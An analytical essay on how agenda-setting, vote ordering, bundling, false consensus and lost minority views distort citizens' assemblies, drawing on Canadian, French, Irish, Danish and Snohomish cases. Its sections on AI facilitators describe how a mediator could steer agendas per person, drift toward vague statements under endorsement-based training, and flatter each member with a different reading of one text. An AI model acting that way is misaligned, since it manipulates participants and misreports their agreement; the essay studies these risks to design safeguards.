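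In *But Is It for Real?* (2007), Lang, who observed almost every weekend meeting, describes two staff decisions that may have hurt MMP. In one, the staff told members to keep to the existing 79 seats, although the written mandate didn't say whether they could recommend a larger legislature. If 30 of those seats had gone to party lists, the province would have been divided into only 49 districts, about 60% larger on average. The two largest existing districts already exceeded 160,000 square kilometres each.

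The staff also recommended designing an STV system first, because it required only about five decisions, compared with 15 or 16 for MMP, and they thought members would more easily feel successful. The members finished their STV design in a weekend and went home pleased. The next weekend they struggled with MMP and left several parts unfinished. At the following meeting they chose STV by 123 votes to 31.

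Several members told Lang afterwards that the seat limit had probably biased the process towards STV. Lang nevertheless concludes that the assembly was independent enough to make an authentic decision, and much of the evidence supports this. Members chose their own criteria, and every small group ranked strong majority government least important, although the lectures had presented stable government as the current system's greatest virtue. The staff refused to reveal their own preferences even when members asked. Several Canadian expert panels had recommended MMP, so members who deferred to experts would probably have chosen that. To reverse the result, 47 of the 154 voters (about 31%) would have had to switch, a larger shift than the partial moderators produced in the Yale experiment.

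The seat limit still fits the definition of steering, because members could see it but had no effective way to contest it. A few kept pointing out that the mandate did not impose the limit, but the staff did not reopen the question, though they could have put it to a vote or asked the government that wrote the mandate.

Campbell (2024), a journalist who admires the assembly, reports that 57.69% of voters supported STV in the 2005 referendum. The proposal needed 60%. The result suggests that the recommendation appealed to people outside the assembly, but it can't show whether they would have preferred MMP, which was not on the ballot.

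### The wording of drafts

Whoever writes the first draft of a proposal determines what others must object to if they disagree. President Macron had promised to pass on the French convention's proposals "without filter", and in return he wanted texts that could readily become law. Members therefore worked out measures in ordinary language, and six legal experts rewrote them as legal provisions.

The convention's voting rules made those texts hard to reject. Under the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat's *Règlement des votes* (2020), a legal text went into the final report unless at least 15 members of the relevant thematic group objected. That was roughly half of a group, since about 150 members were split into five groups, and silence counted as consent. Such a rule saves time when the drafts say what members meant, but few people without legal training can tell whether a clause does. People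 also tend to accept the drafts they are given even when the language is plain, as most did with the AI drafts in the British writing experiment.

Giraudet and colleagues conclude that members chose the ideas and the experts turned them into detailed proposals. Some measures, particularly on buildings, closely reflected expert opinion, while others, such as lower speed limits, differed from what most experts had suggested. The researchers also saw experts push for certain measures or dismiss others, and facilitators didn't always intervene. In a survey at the last session, 38 of 63 respondents said the legal and technical experts had respected their intentions, and 16 said these experts had proposed measures members hadn't thought of. These answers are reassuring but limited, because most members didn't take part and those who did could report only the influence they had noticed.

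Irish members had more control over the text of their ballots. The Citizens' Assembly on Drugs Use reports that the secretariat circulated draft ballot papers before the final meeting and revised them after detailed comments. At the meeting, members settled the wording of each question and could propose substantive changes to the attached explanation. They had to do this and vote in the same weekend.

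### The order and bundling of votes

Even when everyone accepts the options and their wording, the order of the votes can determine the winner. Suppose 99 members have to choose between a tram line (A), more buses (B) and cycle lanes (C), and they form three equal blocs:

- 33 members prefer A to B, and B to C.
- 33 members prefer B to C, and C to A.
- 33 members prefer C to A, and A to B.

In a vote between A and B, the first and third blocs choose A, which wins by 66 to 33. B beats C by the same margin, with the votes of the first and second blocs. But C beats A by 66 to 33, because the second and third blocs both prefer C.

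Suppose the chair puts two of the options to a vote, then matches the winner against the remaining one. There are three possible orders.

| First vote | Result | Second vote | Final winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 66–33 | A against C | C wins 66–33 |
| B against C | B wins 66–33 | B against A | A wins 66–33 |
| A against C | C wins 66–33 | C against B | B wins 66–33 |

The option that the chair holds back until the last vote always wins. A chair who knows the members' preferences can therefore produce any of the three results while appearing to decide only the order of the votes. Whichever option wins, two-thirds of the members would have preferred one of the losing options.

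This works only because the majority preferences form a loop. If one option would beat each of the others in a direct vote, it wins in any order, as long as members vote for what they prefer. Organisers can check for a loop by asking members to rank all the options and calculating the result of every pairing. If they find a loop, they should report that the assembly has no stable majority preference.

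The counting rule can also change the result, as it did in the vote on cannabis at Ireland's drugs assembly. Members first rejected the status quo and then, as Newstalk (2023) reported, decided to consider different approaches for different drugs. On cannabis they could rank five options. According to The Irish Times' *Citizens’ Assembly votes to end current approach to possession of drugs* (2023), legalisation and regulation received 36 first preferences, a comprehensive health-led approach 23 and the status quo 10. As other options were eliminated, their supporters' votes passed to their next choices. Legalisation gained only two votes, while the health-led approach gained 16 and won by 39 to 38. If the option with the most first preferences had won, the assembly would have recommended legalisation.

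Afterwards, a member complained that the organisers hadn't explained the voting system properly and that a number of people had marked only one option. The Journal reported that the chair, Paul Reid, was unconvinced because Irish elections use the same system. But the missing preferences could have changed the result. The final round had 77 votes, although 87 members had voted on drug possession at the same meeting. If the same 87 voted on cannabis, ten of their ballots did not count for either finalist, and legalisation would have won with two more votes.

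Some members were already suspicious before the voting, when one described a "managed Assembly with a predecided outcome", according to KFM Radio. The next day, members asked for the recommendations to mention the confusion, Hot Press (2023) reported.

Little in the official record suggests that somebody arranged the result. The Citizens' Assembly on Drugs Use (2023) scheduled an explanation by an electoral specialist before the first ballot. Members voted in secret, and two of them, drawn at random from volunteers, oversaw the count. The official report states the one-vote margin and describes the assembly as clearly divided. Even so, a direct vote between the last two options would have taken a few minutes and removed most of the doubt.

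Bundling can produce misleading majorities in another way. Suppose each of three blocs of 33 members badly wants one measure and mildly dislikes the other two blocs' measures. If members vote on the measures separately, each one fails by 66 to 33. If they vote on all three as a package, each bloc accepts two measures it mildly dislikes to get the one it badly wants, and the package passes by 99 to 0. That may be a sensible compromise, but the unanimous vote hides that most members oppose each measure on its own.

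French members voted on 44 blocks, each containing between one and 13 measures, and approved 43 of them. All the approved blocks received at least 85% support except a lower speed limit on motorways, which received 60%. The block that failed would have cut the working week from 35 to 28 hours. Giraudet and colleagues think block voting raised the approval rates, because members could not easily reject one measure without rejecting the rest of its block.

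Many members objected to voting by block and to learning the rules only hours beforehand. The written rules, dated 30 May, three weeks before the final session, already provided for a single vote on each block but left the format of that session open. Members also had an earlier chance to change or delete individual measures, but not add new ones, through amendments that each needed 20 supporters. The deadline for amendments was eight days after the session at which the groups presented their work to each other.

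Bundling probably inflated support more than it changed which measures passed. Members also voted on 78 ways of paying for the programme, and 75 of them won a majority, although support exceeded 70% for only a few landmark proposals. The comparison is rough, because taxes tend to be less popular than the things they pay for. Members' trust in each other's work may also have raised support for the blocks. Each member had worked on only about a fifth of the measures, but survey respondents rated their confidence in the other groups' work at an average of 7.8 out of 10.

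### How an AI facilitator could steer

In principle, an AI facilitator could steer at every one of these points, often before anyone noticed there was a decision to make. For example, an organiser might ask a language model to turn a thousand comments about traffic into a discussion question. "How can the city reduce car use?" and "How can people get to work faster?" might both reflect the comments, but the first assumes that members want fewer cars. Theme names can have a similar effect. Members will probably discuss complaints about parking charges differently if the model files them under "resistance to change" rather than "cost of living".

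An AI mediator could also steer by choosing which drafts people see. It can write 20 group statements in a minute, but few members will want to read them all. If the system shows them only two, their votes don't measure support for the other 18. The Habermas Machine has the same problem, since it selects from several candidate drafts. Members' preferences can also form a loop, in which a majority prefers draft A to B, B to C, and C to A. A system that decides which drafts to compare, and in what order, can then determine the winner even when every comparison is fair.

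Software can also give each participant a different agenda. A human chair reads one list of options to the whole room, whereas an AI facilitator could reorder or shorten the list for each person based on their predicted preferences. Members might then believe they had all chosen from the same list when they had not.

This can happen even if the developer has no political motive. A system that selects drafts for broad approval might regularly discard those that state a disagreement sharply, because fewer people are likely to approve of them.

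AI makes one of the failures in "Talking Energy", the lack of an audit trail, easier to avoid. Software can automatically save every draft with the instructions that produced it and the time of each change, so an organiser who uses it has little excuse for not having this record.

### Giving participants control of the agenda

Participants should be able to amend the question. If the law or the commissioning authority has fixed it, they should at least be able to ask the authority for clarification and record their objections. When an AI facilitator writes a question, the organiser should present it as a proposal, alongside alternative wordings and the comments it came from.

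Participants should also be able to add options. An option with enough support should go on the ballot even if the AI predicts it will lose. The French threshold of 20 supporters among 150 members seems reasonable. The French ban on adding measures makes sense near the end, when nobody would have time to examine a new one, but earlier it would give too much power to whoever wrote the first list.

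The third safeguard is to give members access to rejected drafts, with the reason for each rejection. Most members won't read them all, but the safeguard is sufficient if members can search the drafts, a small number of members can force a vote on a draft the system rejected, and an independent reviewer reads a random sample.

Organisers can reduce the power of bundling by making separate votes the default. At a later French convention, on children's time, CESE had members vote on each proposal separately. If discussion didn't settle which of two versions of a proposal to adopt, CESE planned to put both to the vote. If organisers do use packages, a modest number of members should be able to require a separate vote on a measure. A practice ballot a week earlier would also have shown the Irish organisers whether members understood how to rank the options.

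These rights don't protect members from one-sided evidence, because people can't easily ask for a speaker or a fact they have never heard of. Roberts, in *Citizen assemblies must report on expert diversity and inclusion*, argues that organisers should consider diversity when selecting experts and be transparent about how they choose them. Terra Nova's *Citizen’s Climate Convention* proposes legal guarantees of independent organisers, varied information and a transparent process, enforceable against the authority that commissions an assembly.

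All of this takes time, and a determined minority could use amendments to delay a decision. An assembly that meets for six weekends can spend an hour of the first weekend discussing its question. A two-hour online discussion probably can't, so its organisers should publish the question and the options beforehand and present the result as an answer to that question, chosen from those options.

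## False consensus

An assembly with a fair question, balanced evidence and an open list of options can still report agreement that doesn't exist. False consensus is reported agreement that participants would not confirm if asked privately and specifically. The questions need to be private because people sometimes go along with a group, and specific because participants may have read the same sentence in different ways.

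In psychology, the "false consensus effect" is a person's tendency to overestimate how many others share their view. This tendency can contribute to false consensus in a group, since a member who assumes that everybody reads a text the same way has little reason to ask how others read it.

People can genuinely agree for different reasons. A cyclist and a shopkeeper may both want a street closed to cars, one for safety and the other for trade. A compromise is also genuine if members know what they gave up and the report doesn't present the result as everyone's first choice. Members who disagree on the answer can still reach a meta-consensus, which means they agree on what the dispute is about and which positions are legitimate.

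Going along under pressure is harder to detect because it looks like persuasion. In an experiment in *Deliberation and Polarization*, 216 people divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. When they discussed the division in groups, selfish members of mixed groups gave up the most, and generous members kept slightly more than before. These effects disappeared when people decided alone again. They may have sincerely accepted the group's division as fair without wanting it for themselves, but it would have been wrong to report that the discussion had made them more generous.

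### A sentence that five people can sign

Suppose five people discuss immigration. Three want to admit more immigrants and two don't. A mediator proposes the sentence "Immigration should be fair and controlled", and all five endorse it. One takes "fair" to mean treating refugees generously, while another takes it to mean that nobody jumps the queue. "Controlled" could describe any number of immigrants, as long as the government chooses the number.

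The mediator has to ask each of the five what the sentence rules out. A secret ballot on it would not reveal the problem, because nobody pressured them and they would all endorse it again. If the three say it rules out the present limit and the two say it rules out a higher one, they have endorsed different things. If nobody can name a policy it rules out, the sentence commits them to nothing. Asking them to choose between raising the annual limit and leaving it alone then shows the split.

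| Possible problem | Test | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Members go along with the group | Ask each of them privately | All five still endorse the sentence |
| Members read the text differently | Ask what it rules out | They name opposite policies, or none |
| The text avoids the dispute | Ask for a choice between concrete options | Three to two for admitting more |
| The report overstates the agreement | Publish the count for each question | Readers see 5–0 on the sentence and 3–2 on the limit |

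In the third test, whoever writes the options can steer the answer. The test can also create a split among people who haven't thought about numbers, so the ballot should include "no view yet" as an answer.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) advises against relying on a second AI model to judge whether a group statement is faithful. It cites a benchmark with 2,000 expert evaluations, in which models acting as judges consistently overrated other models' answers. The participants are better placed to judge, and answering three short questions takes them a few minutes.

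### Denmark's consensus conferences

The best-known attempt to make citizens agree on a text comes from the Danish Board of Technology, founded in 1986. In its consensus conferences, 12 to 16 citizens spend two weekends preparing and then question experts, interest groups and policymakers in public. They then write a consensus document on a disputed technology. According to *The Danish Consensus Conference* (Perko, 2025), the agreement isn't supposed to come from a majority vote or bargaining. One American campaign group listed 18 countries that had held Danish-style conferences.

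Without a vote, outsiders have no count to check. A document that 14 people fully support would read the same as one that four of them had stopped resisting because it was late.

In *Nations at Ease with Radical Knowledge*, Horst and Irwin (2010) focus more on why governments expect consensus. They call actively pursuing it "consensusing". One of their examples is a 2004 British report on nanotechnology, which recommended public debate "before deeply entrenched or polarized positions appear". Policymakers who think this way treat public doubt as a problem that discussion will fix. Opponents may go quiet only because nobody in power listens to their arguments any more.

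Horst and Irwin call the danger "false consensusness", a play on the Marxist term "false consciousness", but they don't claim that the Danish panels suffered from it. They didn't test whether panel members privately agreed with the panels' documents. They argue that Denmark's conferences grew out of a national tradition, associated with the nineteenth-century priest and politician N.F.S. Grundtvig, in which ordinary people discover the common good by talking. A country that copies the conference without that tradition takes on the demand for consensus but lacks the shared culture that made it plausible.

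Denmark's experience gives little support to the practical argument that citizens should be pressed to agree because politicians can't easily ignore a united panel. Horst and Irwin found it very hard to identify recommendations from the country's consensus conferences that had gone straight into policy, although the sociologist Anthony Giddens wrote that the conferences had directly influenced parliamentary decisions. In 2002 the government nearly closed the Danish Board of Technology, which ran the conferences. Politicians also disregarded most of the recommendations that Denmark's Council of Ethics, an expert body, managed to agree on.

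### Why deliberative polls ask in private

Deliberative polls avoid false consensus by never asking participants to agree. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, explains that when organisers ask a group for consensus, its members converge because that is their task, so the convergence is poor evidence that anyone was persuaded. Asking for a joint decision has a weaker version of the same effect, because it gives people a reason to go along with whichever view is gaining support. A show of hands halfway through can also give them that reason.

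Organisers of deliberative polls therefore discourage participants from announcing which policy they prefer, and ask for preferences in private questionnaires instead. Participants can still argue about what each policy would do and whether those effects would be good.

Luskin and colleagues used these questionnaires to look for three distortions that critics expect from small-group discussion. Their data came from 21 deliberative polls, 11 of them American and five British, with 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. Counting each group once for every issue it discussed gave 2,601 cases. They put every attitude on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral, and defined the distortions as follows:

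- Homogenisation is a fall in the standard deviation of the group's attitudes, meaning that members end up closer together.
- Polarisation is a move of the group's average away from 0.5, towards the extreme it was already nearer to.
- Domination is a move of the group's average towards the starting position of its men, its better-educated members or its richer members.

| Distortion | Share of cases | Average change |
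|---|---|---|
| Homogenisation | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarisation | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

The ranges for domination cover gender, education, income and all three combined. A negative average means groups tended to move the other way. Homogenisation was the only distortion that occurred in more than half the cases, and it was tiny. In a group of 20 people spread across most of the scale, the standard deviation falls by 0.015 if two of them move 0.1 closer to the middle.

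The groups stayed spread out even though the average participant moved by about a fifth of the scale, because these moves mostly didn't bring participants' views closer together.

The study had no comparison groups told to reach consensus, so it can't show that private questionnaires prevented convergence. The random samples, briefing papers and moderators may also have helped. Luskin and colleagues infer from the small distortions that participants were weighing the arguments on their merits, which is plausible but indirect. Two of them, Luskin and Fishkin, have a stake in the method.

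Even so, the result is a useful baseline. If days of balanced discussion barely narrow the spread of opinion, an organiser whose divided group becomes unanimous after an hour with an AI mediator should ask the members privately whether they agree.

Confidentiality does not change who chooses the questions. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) point out in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* that participants in a deliberative poll still decide among a restricted set of options that someone else defined. A citizens' assembly can write its own options, but it then has to condense hundreds of remarks into a short text.

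### How disagreement drops out of the record

Schritt (2025), in *The Futures of Deliberative Democracy*, studied six citizens' panels of various kinds and concluded that they operated as "consensus machines". Members wrote ideas on cards, facilitators grouped the cards, and members stuck dots on the ones they preferred. The process then repeated with fewer ideas.

Each step removed some disagreement. When members at a table argued for a while without producing a card, the moderator would ask what to write or suggest a keyword, so a dispute that needed three sentences became a phrase. Cards with similar phrases were then grouped. Because members placed their dots in public, they could see which ideas were popular and add their dots to those. Everyone knew the report was due soon, which made it harder to reopen an argument.

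If each round keeps only the most popular third of the ideas, three rounds reduce 27 ideas to one. Nobody has to reject the other 26 on their merits, and readers of the final report may never learn that they existed.

Schritt's observations show how a record can become tidier than the discussion behind it. They don't show that members would have disowned the final reports, since Schritt describes no private survey that asked them. Some of the panels also allowed minority reports. The cards and dots are weak evidence for the broader conclusion that such panels mainly help governments manage their populations, which depends on who commissions the panels and what happens to the results.

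Facilitators can remedy false consensus with little effort by writing both sides of a dispute on one card and having members place their voting dots in secret. An AI summariser could also keep every original remark attached to the phrase that replaced it, which is impractical with paper cards.

### Counting the votes in Snohomish County

Separate votes and a high threshold showed the organisers of Snohomish County's assembly on AI how much support each recommendation had. In the final session, described in KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), members voted anonymously on their phones, and a recommendation needed at least 80% support to pass. Thirty-five passed. Several dozen others won between 50% and 80%, and the final report included them under the label "broad support".

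New America gives the total as more than 50 proposals, though the second group seems large enough to put it at 60 or higher. The number of voters was smaller than the published size of the assembly suggests. Of the 40 residents selected, 32 came on the first day and 29 took part in the final decisions, according to Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, an article written in partnership with a vendor whose chief executive had spoken to the assembly. If all 29 voted on every proposal, the percentages correspond to these counts:

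| Support | Votes out of 29 | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 29 | 1 |
| Over 95% | 28 | 7 |
| 80% to 95% | 24 to 27 | 27 |
| 50% to 80% | 15 to 23 | Several dozen, published as having "broad support" |

One proposal was that the county should use AI as a tool for employees and not to replace a whole department or class of job. It received 23 votes (79%), one too few to pass. A report that listed only the successful recommendations would have hidden how close the members came to adopting it.

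Vote counts don't show whether a recommendation is vague. The only unanimous recommendation was that the county should weigh the scale of the problem and the tool's efficiency, accuracy and accountability, and use AI only if it is "the best solution". An enthusiast and an opponent of AI can both accept that while disagreeing about when AI is the best solution. Another recommendation, with over 95% support, was that the county should consider the budget implications.

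But others with over 95% support are specific. One requires the county to tell residents immediately, in plain language or with an obvious banner, when they are dealing with an AI communication system. Another requires an employee to check any algorithmic outcome that harms a resident and to provide an appeal. Nearly everyone in a divided group can agree on something definite, so a high vote isn't in itself a sign of empty wording.

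Members also disagreed about the error rate above which the county should stop using an AI system. One group wanted a limit of 15%, while others preferred one closer to 5%. They would all have agreed that "AI systems should be accurate", but that statement would not have given the county a limit to apply.

According to Barrett and Greene, members could watch the count change as the votes came in. Anonymity protected each voter from the neighbours' disapproval, but showing the running total was a flaw because it can still pull late voters towards the majority, much as public dots can. The organisers could have hidden the total until the vote closed.

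Labels can also lose their meaning when other people report them. Richmond (2026), in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*, said the 35 successful recommendations had "broad support", the phrase the assembly's report used for the group with weaker support. A published count of 24 to 5 is much harder to misread.

### Why an AI mediator might drift towards vague text

A human mediator may choose vague wording to get home on time. An AI mediator might do it because of how its developers trained it. The argument has four steps:

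1. The developers train the system to produce statements that participants endorse.
2. On a disputed question, each specific commitment costs the statement some endorsements.
3. Participants penalise vagueness less than they penalise a commitment they dislike.
4. The system can produce vague statements, so training will make it more likely to do so.

The first premise is true of at least one important system, the Habermas Machine, which generates group statements "with the goal of maximizing group approval ratings", according to *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. The second is hard to deny, and the fourth follows from how such training works if the other three hold. But the third is an empirical claim about people and could be false.

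In a simple model, a statement makes k specific claims, and a reader accepts each one independently with probability p. If readers endorse a statement only when they accept all its claims, the share who endorse it is p^k. Each extra claim then reduces support, so the best way to win endorsements is to make as few claims as possible.

Suppose readers also reject statements that say too little. Half of them reject a statement with one claim for this reason, and each further claim halves that share. The share who endorse a statement with k claims is then p^k × (1 − 0.5^k).

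| Claims in the statement | Mild topic (p = 0.9), readers tolerate vagueness | Mild topic (p = 0.9), readers dislike it | Divisive topic (p = 0.6), readers dislike it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 45% | 30% |
| 2 | 81% | 61% | 27% |
| 3 | 73% | 64% | 19% |
| 4 | 66% | 62% | 12% |
| 5 | 59% | 57% | 8% |

On the mild topic, readers' dislike of empty text raises the number of claims in the best statement to three. On the divisive topic, that dislike is too weak, and the best statement still makes only one. The figures are invented, but they suggest that participants' impatience with platitudes will protect them less from empty statements when the topic is more divisive.

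An endorsement score also can't distinguish a good statement from a bad one when people endorse both equally. All five people in the immigration example might endorse "fair and controlled", and all five might also endorse an accurate report that they split three to two. Both statements would get the same score, so training on it wouldn't favor the accurate report.

*Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, by the philosopher Alessandro Volpe, makes the deeper objection that a machine for generating consensus raises problems about the nature of the agreement. The machine is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that in a fair discussion only the better argument should prevail. As Zaghouani reports the claim, Habermas sees some consensus as a precondition for the kind of discussion that should guide deliberation, not as the goal around which deliberation should be organised.

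Other readers have some reason to connect Habermas more closely with agreement. In his ethics, a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in rational discussion. But a mediator need not aim for agreement just because it is a test of validity. Agreement that people reach freely is a sign that the reasons for a norm are good. Whatever Habermas intended, it is no longer a sign of this if a mediator obtains it by rewording the norm until nobody objects.

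### Flattery

Language models also tend to be sycophantic, giving answers that please the user. Enríquez and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2025 in which this tendency amplified extreme views that the models should have moderated. They add that users may prefer validation to productive disagreement, so training a model on user satisfaction can make it more sycophantic. In the six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested in 2026, political answers also shifted towards the apparent views of the person asking.

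These findings concern a model talking with one user, whom it can please by agreeing. It can't agree with both sides of a divided group, so the easiest way to please everyone is to write something that avoids the dispute. This is an inference from the evidence on single users. A direct test would compare how specific a model's statements are when a group agrees and when it is divided.

Flattery could do more damage if the mediator talks to each member separately. If members ask what "controlled" means, it might tell one that the statement leaves room for a higher limit and another that it keeps numbers down. Each would then endorse the statement with more confidence, and an ordinary private ballot would record a consensus that doesn't exist. Organisers can prevent this by attaching one written explanation to every group statement and having the system answer questions about its meaning only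 from that explanation. They can also ask members what the statement rules out and compare their answers.

### The case for seeking agreement

Agreement is still worth seeking. A council has to set a budget and a government has to set an immigration limit, even if citizens disagree. When an assembly reports only that opinions differ, officials choose for themselves and can cite whichever opinion suits them. *Beyond Consensus?* (2017) reports that Irwin has since asked whether scholars should value "the art of closure". People who dislike manufactured agreement can underestimate the drawbacks of endless discussion.

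Looking for agreement can also reveal real agreement. The Snohomish members arrived with strong views for and against AI, but found that almost all of them wanted to know when they were talking to a machine. A mediator who looked only for disagreement might have missed that.

A group statement can also record a disagreement that discussion has clarified but not removed. Revel and Pénigaud envisage AI syntheses that set out the smallest workable area of consensus together with tensions that members can't reconcile. Zaghouani turns a similar idea into a requirement. Every draft would have to cover the main groups of opinion, include at least one minority criticism and contain a "tension" line that names the unresolved conflict. The system would choose among drafts with this formula:

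α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

Coverage measures how well the draft represents each group of opinions, diversity does the same for minority groups, and erasure penalizes the draft for leaving out important criticisms. The four Greek letters are weights, and Zaghouani wants facilitators and participants' representatives to agree on limits for them before the discussion starts, since a large α brings back the original problem.

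The proposal is a blueprint, and its scores depend on software that measures how similar two texts are. Such software could count "members considered the level of immigration" as good coverage of both sides. The tension line can also name a conflict but be too vague to inform a minister, as in "Members held a range of views on numbers."

For the five people in the example, a useful statement might read: "We all want the government to set an annual limit and apply the same rules to every applicant. Three of us want the limit raised and two do not. We all think both positions are reasonable." The last sentence is a claim of meta-consensus, which the mediator should check in private like any other claim, because the two in the minority may not want to call the majority's view reasonable, or may do so only to be polite.

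## Suppression of minority views

Suppose a citizens' assembly votes 90 to 9 to close a town's high street to cars. The nine opponents hold a minority position. One supporter, a paramedic, wants the closure because ambulances would reach the hospital faster, a reason nobody else gives. The assembly's seven disabled members split four to three in favour.

An official who wrote only that the assembly supports the closure would leave out the nine members who did not support it. If the official then gave cleaner air as the reason, they would also leave out the paramedic's argument, even though she supported the closure. A paragraph on what disabled members want would also mislead readers, because those members want different things.

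A minority view is a position or reason that few participants hold, whatever their social group, so a rich landlord can hold one. A separate problem is that other people may talk over members of disadvantaged groups or discount what they say. This can happen even to large groups, such as women, who make up about half of most assemblies. Adding members of a group also doesn't guarantee that anyone will raise its concerns. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Goedert (2013) noted that researchers had not yet studied whether more women in a group meant more discussion of women's distinctive concerns.

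A minority view can get lost because its holder never voices it, because nobody writes it down, or because the voting rule gives it no effect. Organisers need to know which of these happened, because a remedy for one may not fix another. Equal speaking turns, for example, can't help someone whose remark the facilitator filed under the wrong theme.

### Who speaks

Elstub and Khoban point out that random selection can leave small minorities out of an assembly altogether. If a group is 2% of the population and organisers draw 99 people purely at random, there is about a 14% chance (0.98^99) that nobody from the group will be chosen. Organisers can deliberately select extra members from such groups. Critics call this impractical, while defenders say it offsets injustices elsewhere in society.

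Among those who do attend, the group's decision rule affects who talks. For *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) put students and other local people into groups of five between August 2007 and February 2009. They randomly varied the number of women from none to five and whether the group would decide by majority or unanimously. Each group had to choose the most just principle for redistributing money that participants knew they would later earn from work tasks. Participants didn't yet know what the tasks were, so they could hardly tell who would gain. The researchers measured how much each person spoke and how influential the others thought that person was.

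Karpowitz and colleagues found that, overall, women spoke substantially less than men and had less influence. The gap disappeared when a group had few women and needed unanimity, and when it had many women and decided by majority. They argue that under unanimity the others need every vote, so they have to include people who are outnumbered, whereas numbers matter more under majority rule. By the same logic, a unanimity rule can help the few men in a mostly female group speak more than their share.

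No decision rule is therefore best for every table. An assembly that decides by majority could seat women together so that they outnumber men at some tables, but other tables would then have fewer women. Karpowitz and colleagues acknowledge that requiring unanimity can produce false consensus by pressuring dissenters to give way at the end.

A high threshold might keep some of the benefit with less of that pressure. According to Elstub and Khoban, the mayor of Gdansk has promised to carry out any recommendation with more than 80% support. In an assembly of 99, 20 opponents could block a recommendation, so the majority has a reason to listen to them. The experiment didn't test this kind of threshold. A high threshold also protects only members who oppose a change, so it wouldn't help 20 members who want something new.

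Evidence from actual assemblies and polls is mixed. At Ireland's Convention on the Constitution (2012–2014), men spoke more often in full sessions, but women participated more at the round tables. Elstub and Khoban also cite studies in which women and working-class participants contributed less, and one in which differences in skill and status had no effect on speaking time or influence. An organiser who measured talk only in the Convention's full sessions would have missed most of what women said.

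Equal talking time doesn't guarantee equal influence. *Political Deliberation* (Myers and Mendelberg, 2013) describes another test: whether a piece of information has the same effect whoever introduces it. It also warns that a discussion can concentrate on what members of the majority already know. A paramedic's argument, for example, is vulnerable if nobody else at the table can confirm or develop it.

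Organisers can also let members of a disadvantaged group talk among themselves before they join the others. In older studies that Karpowitz and colleagues review, women in all-female groups were more likely to start an exchange, and to be spoken to, than women in mixed groups. Disabled members who met separately might discover that several of them have trouble with the same crossing, and bring the full assembly one detailed objection instead of a few brief complaints.

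Those studies measured what happened inside the separate groups, so they don't show that the women spoke more after rejoining the men, or that decisions changed. Separate discussion can also create a new minority within the group. If the seven disabled members had to return with a joint position on the high street, the three opponents would be outvoted before the main discussion began. Attendance should therefore be voluntary, and organisers should ask the group to list its concerns, not to vote on an answer.

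### What reaches the record

Even when people speak up, the official response can leave out their reasons. Elstub and Khoban describe a consultation on racism and discrimination in Toronto, in which residents from racialised minorities complained of exclusion and pointed to inequalities in jobs and income. The city suggested mentoring programmes for immigrant workers, as if the problem were something the workers lacked.

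Moderators also drop some views when they choose which questions to put to experts. *Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) audited 12 sessions of deliberative polls run by Stanford's lab. Its standard, taken from research on committee elections, is that if *n* people submit questions and there is time for *k*, any group of at least *n/k* people with similar interests should get a question that reflects those interests.

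The moderators' lists failed this test in six of the 12 sessions. In the worst case, 293 people submitted questions and the experts took 11, so any 27 people with a shared interest had a claim to one of the 11. The audit found a group of about 60 people who would all have been better served by the same unasked question than by any on the list. Even a random selection of questions would have done better on average in that session.

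A program that searched for the fairest selection of participants' own questions passed every time, while questions written by the language model GPT-4o failed in three sessions on average. But De and colleagues had to infer what people wanted from how closely each question resembled the one they had submitted. Someone who asked about costs may have cared just as much about fairness, so a survey of the participants could give different results.

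AI summaries can also represent minority opinions less well than other opinions, as those of every model tested in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) did.

The usual safeguards for minority views in an assembly's final report are published vote counts and minority reports. A count shows how close a vote was, as with the one-vote margin on cannabis in Ireland, but not why people dissented. A minister could learn from a minority report whether the nine opponents of closing the high street were worried about shops or about parking for disabled people.

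A minority report can mislead as well. Its drafter speaks for people who may have voted the same way for different reasons, and a long, well-written dissent can make a small group seem much larger. It also covers only the losing side, so it would leave out the paramedic. Organisers can fix both problems by asking every member to write a one-line reason on the ballot and publishing how many people gave each reason for and against.

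### Choosing one statement

When a group has to settle on one text, the rule for combining members' preferences determines how much weight a minority gets. Suppose ten people score three drafts from 1 to 7, and six of them share one set of opinions while the other four share another.

| | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from each of the six | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Score from each of the four | 2 | 4 | 7 |
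| Total | 50 | 46 | 34 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 4 | 1 |

A rule that adds up the scores picks S1. A rule that protects the worst-off person picks S2, the draft whose lowest score is highest. Ranked voting uses only the order in which people place the drafts and also picks S1, which beats each of the others by six votes to four.

Each of the six scores S2 two points lower than S1, and each of the four scores it two points higher. S2 therefore has the lower total, but comparing totals assumes that a point means the same to everyone. Tessler and colleagues call this assumption questionable and add that summing scores may tempt people to exaggerate. If each of the four gave S2 a 6 instead of a 4, its total would rise to 54 and it would win.

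A rule that protects the worst-off is even easier to exploit. If just one of the six scored S2 as 1, S2's lowest score would fall below S1's, and S1 would win. People can't exaggerate how strongly they feel in a ranking, although they can still misstate their order. But a ranked vote also doesn't show whether a minority finds S1 tolerable or can't bear it.

The Habermas Machine selects its statements by ranked voting. Tessler and colleagues report that the machine gave minority opinions roughly proportional weight, and more than proportional weight after participants had written critiques. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) that this holds only on average. In any particular group, ranked voting can ignore 49% of the members.

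They propose giving each minority a veto in proportion to its size. A group of people can block a draft if they all prefer enough of the other drafts to it. "Enough" means that their share of the participants and the share of drafts they prefer add up to more than 100%. In the example:

- The four (40%) prefer S2 and S3 (67% of the drafts) to S1. That makes 107%, so they block S1.
- The six (60%) prefer S1 and S2 (67%) to S3. That makes 127%, so they block S3.
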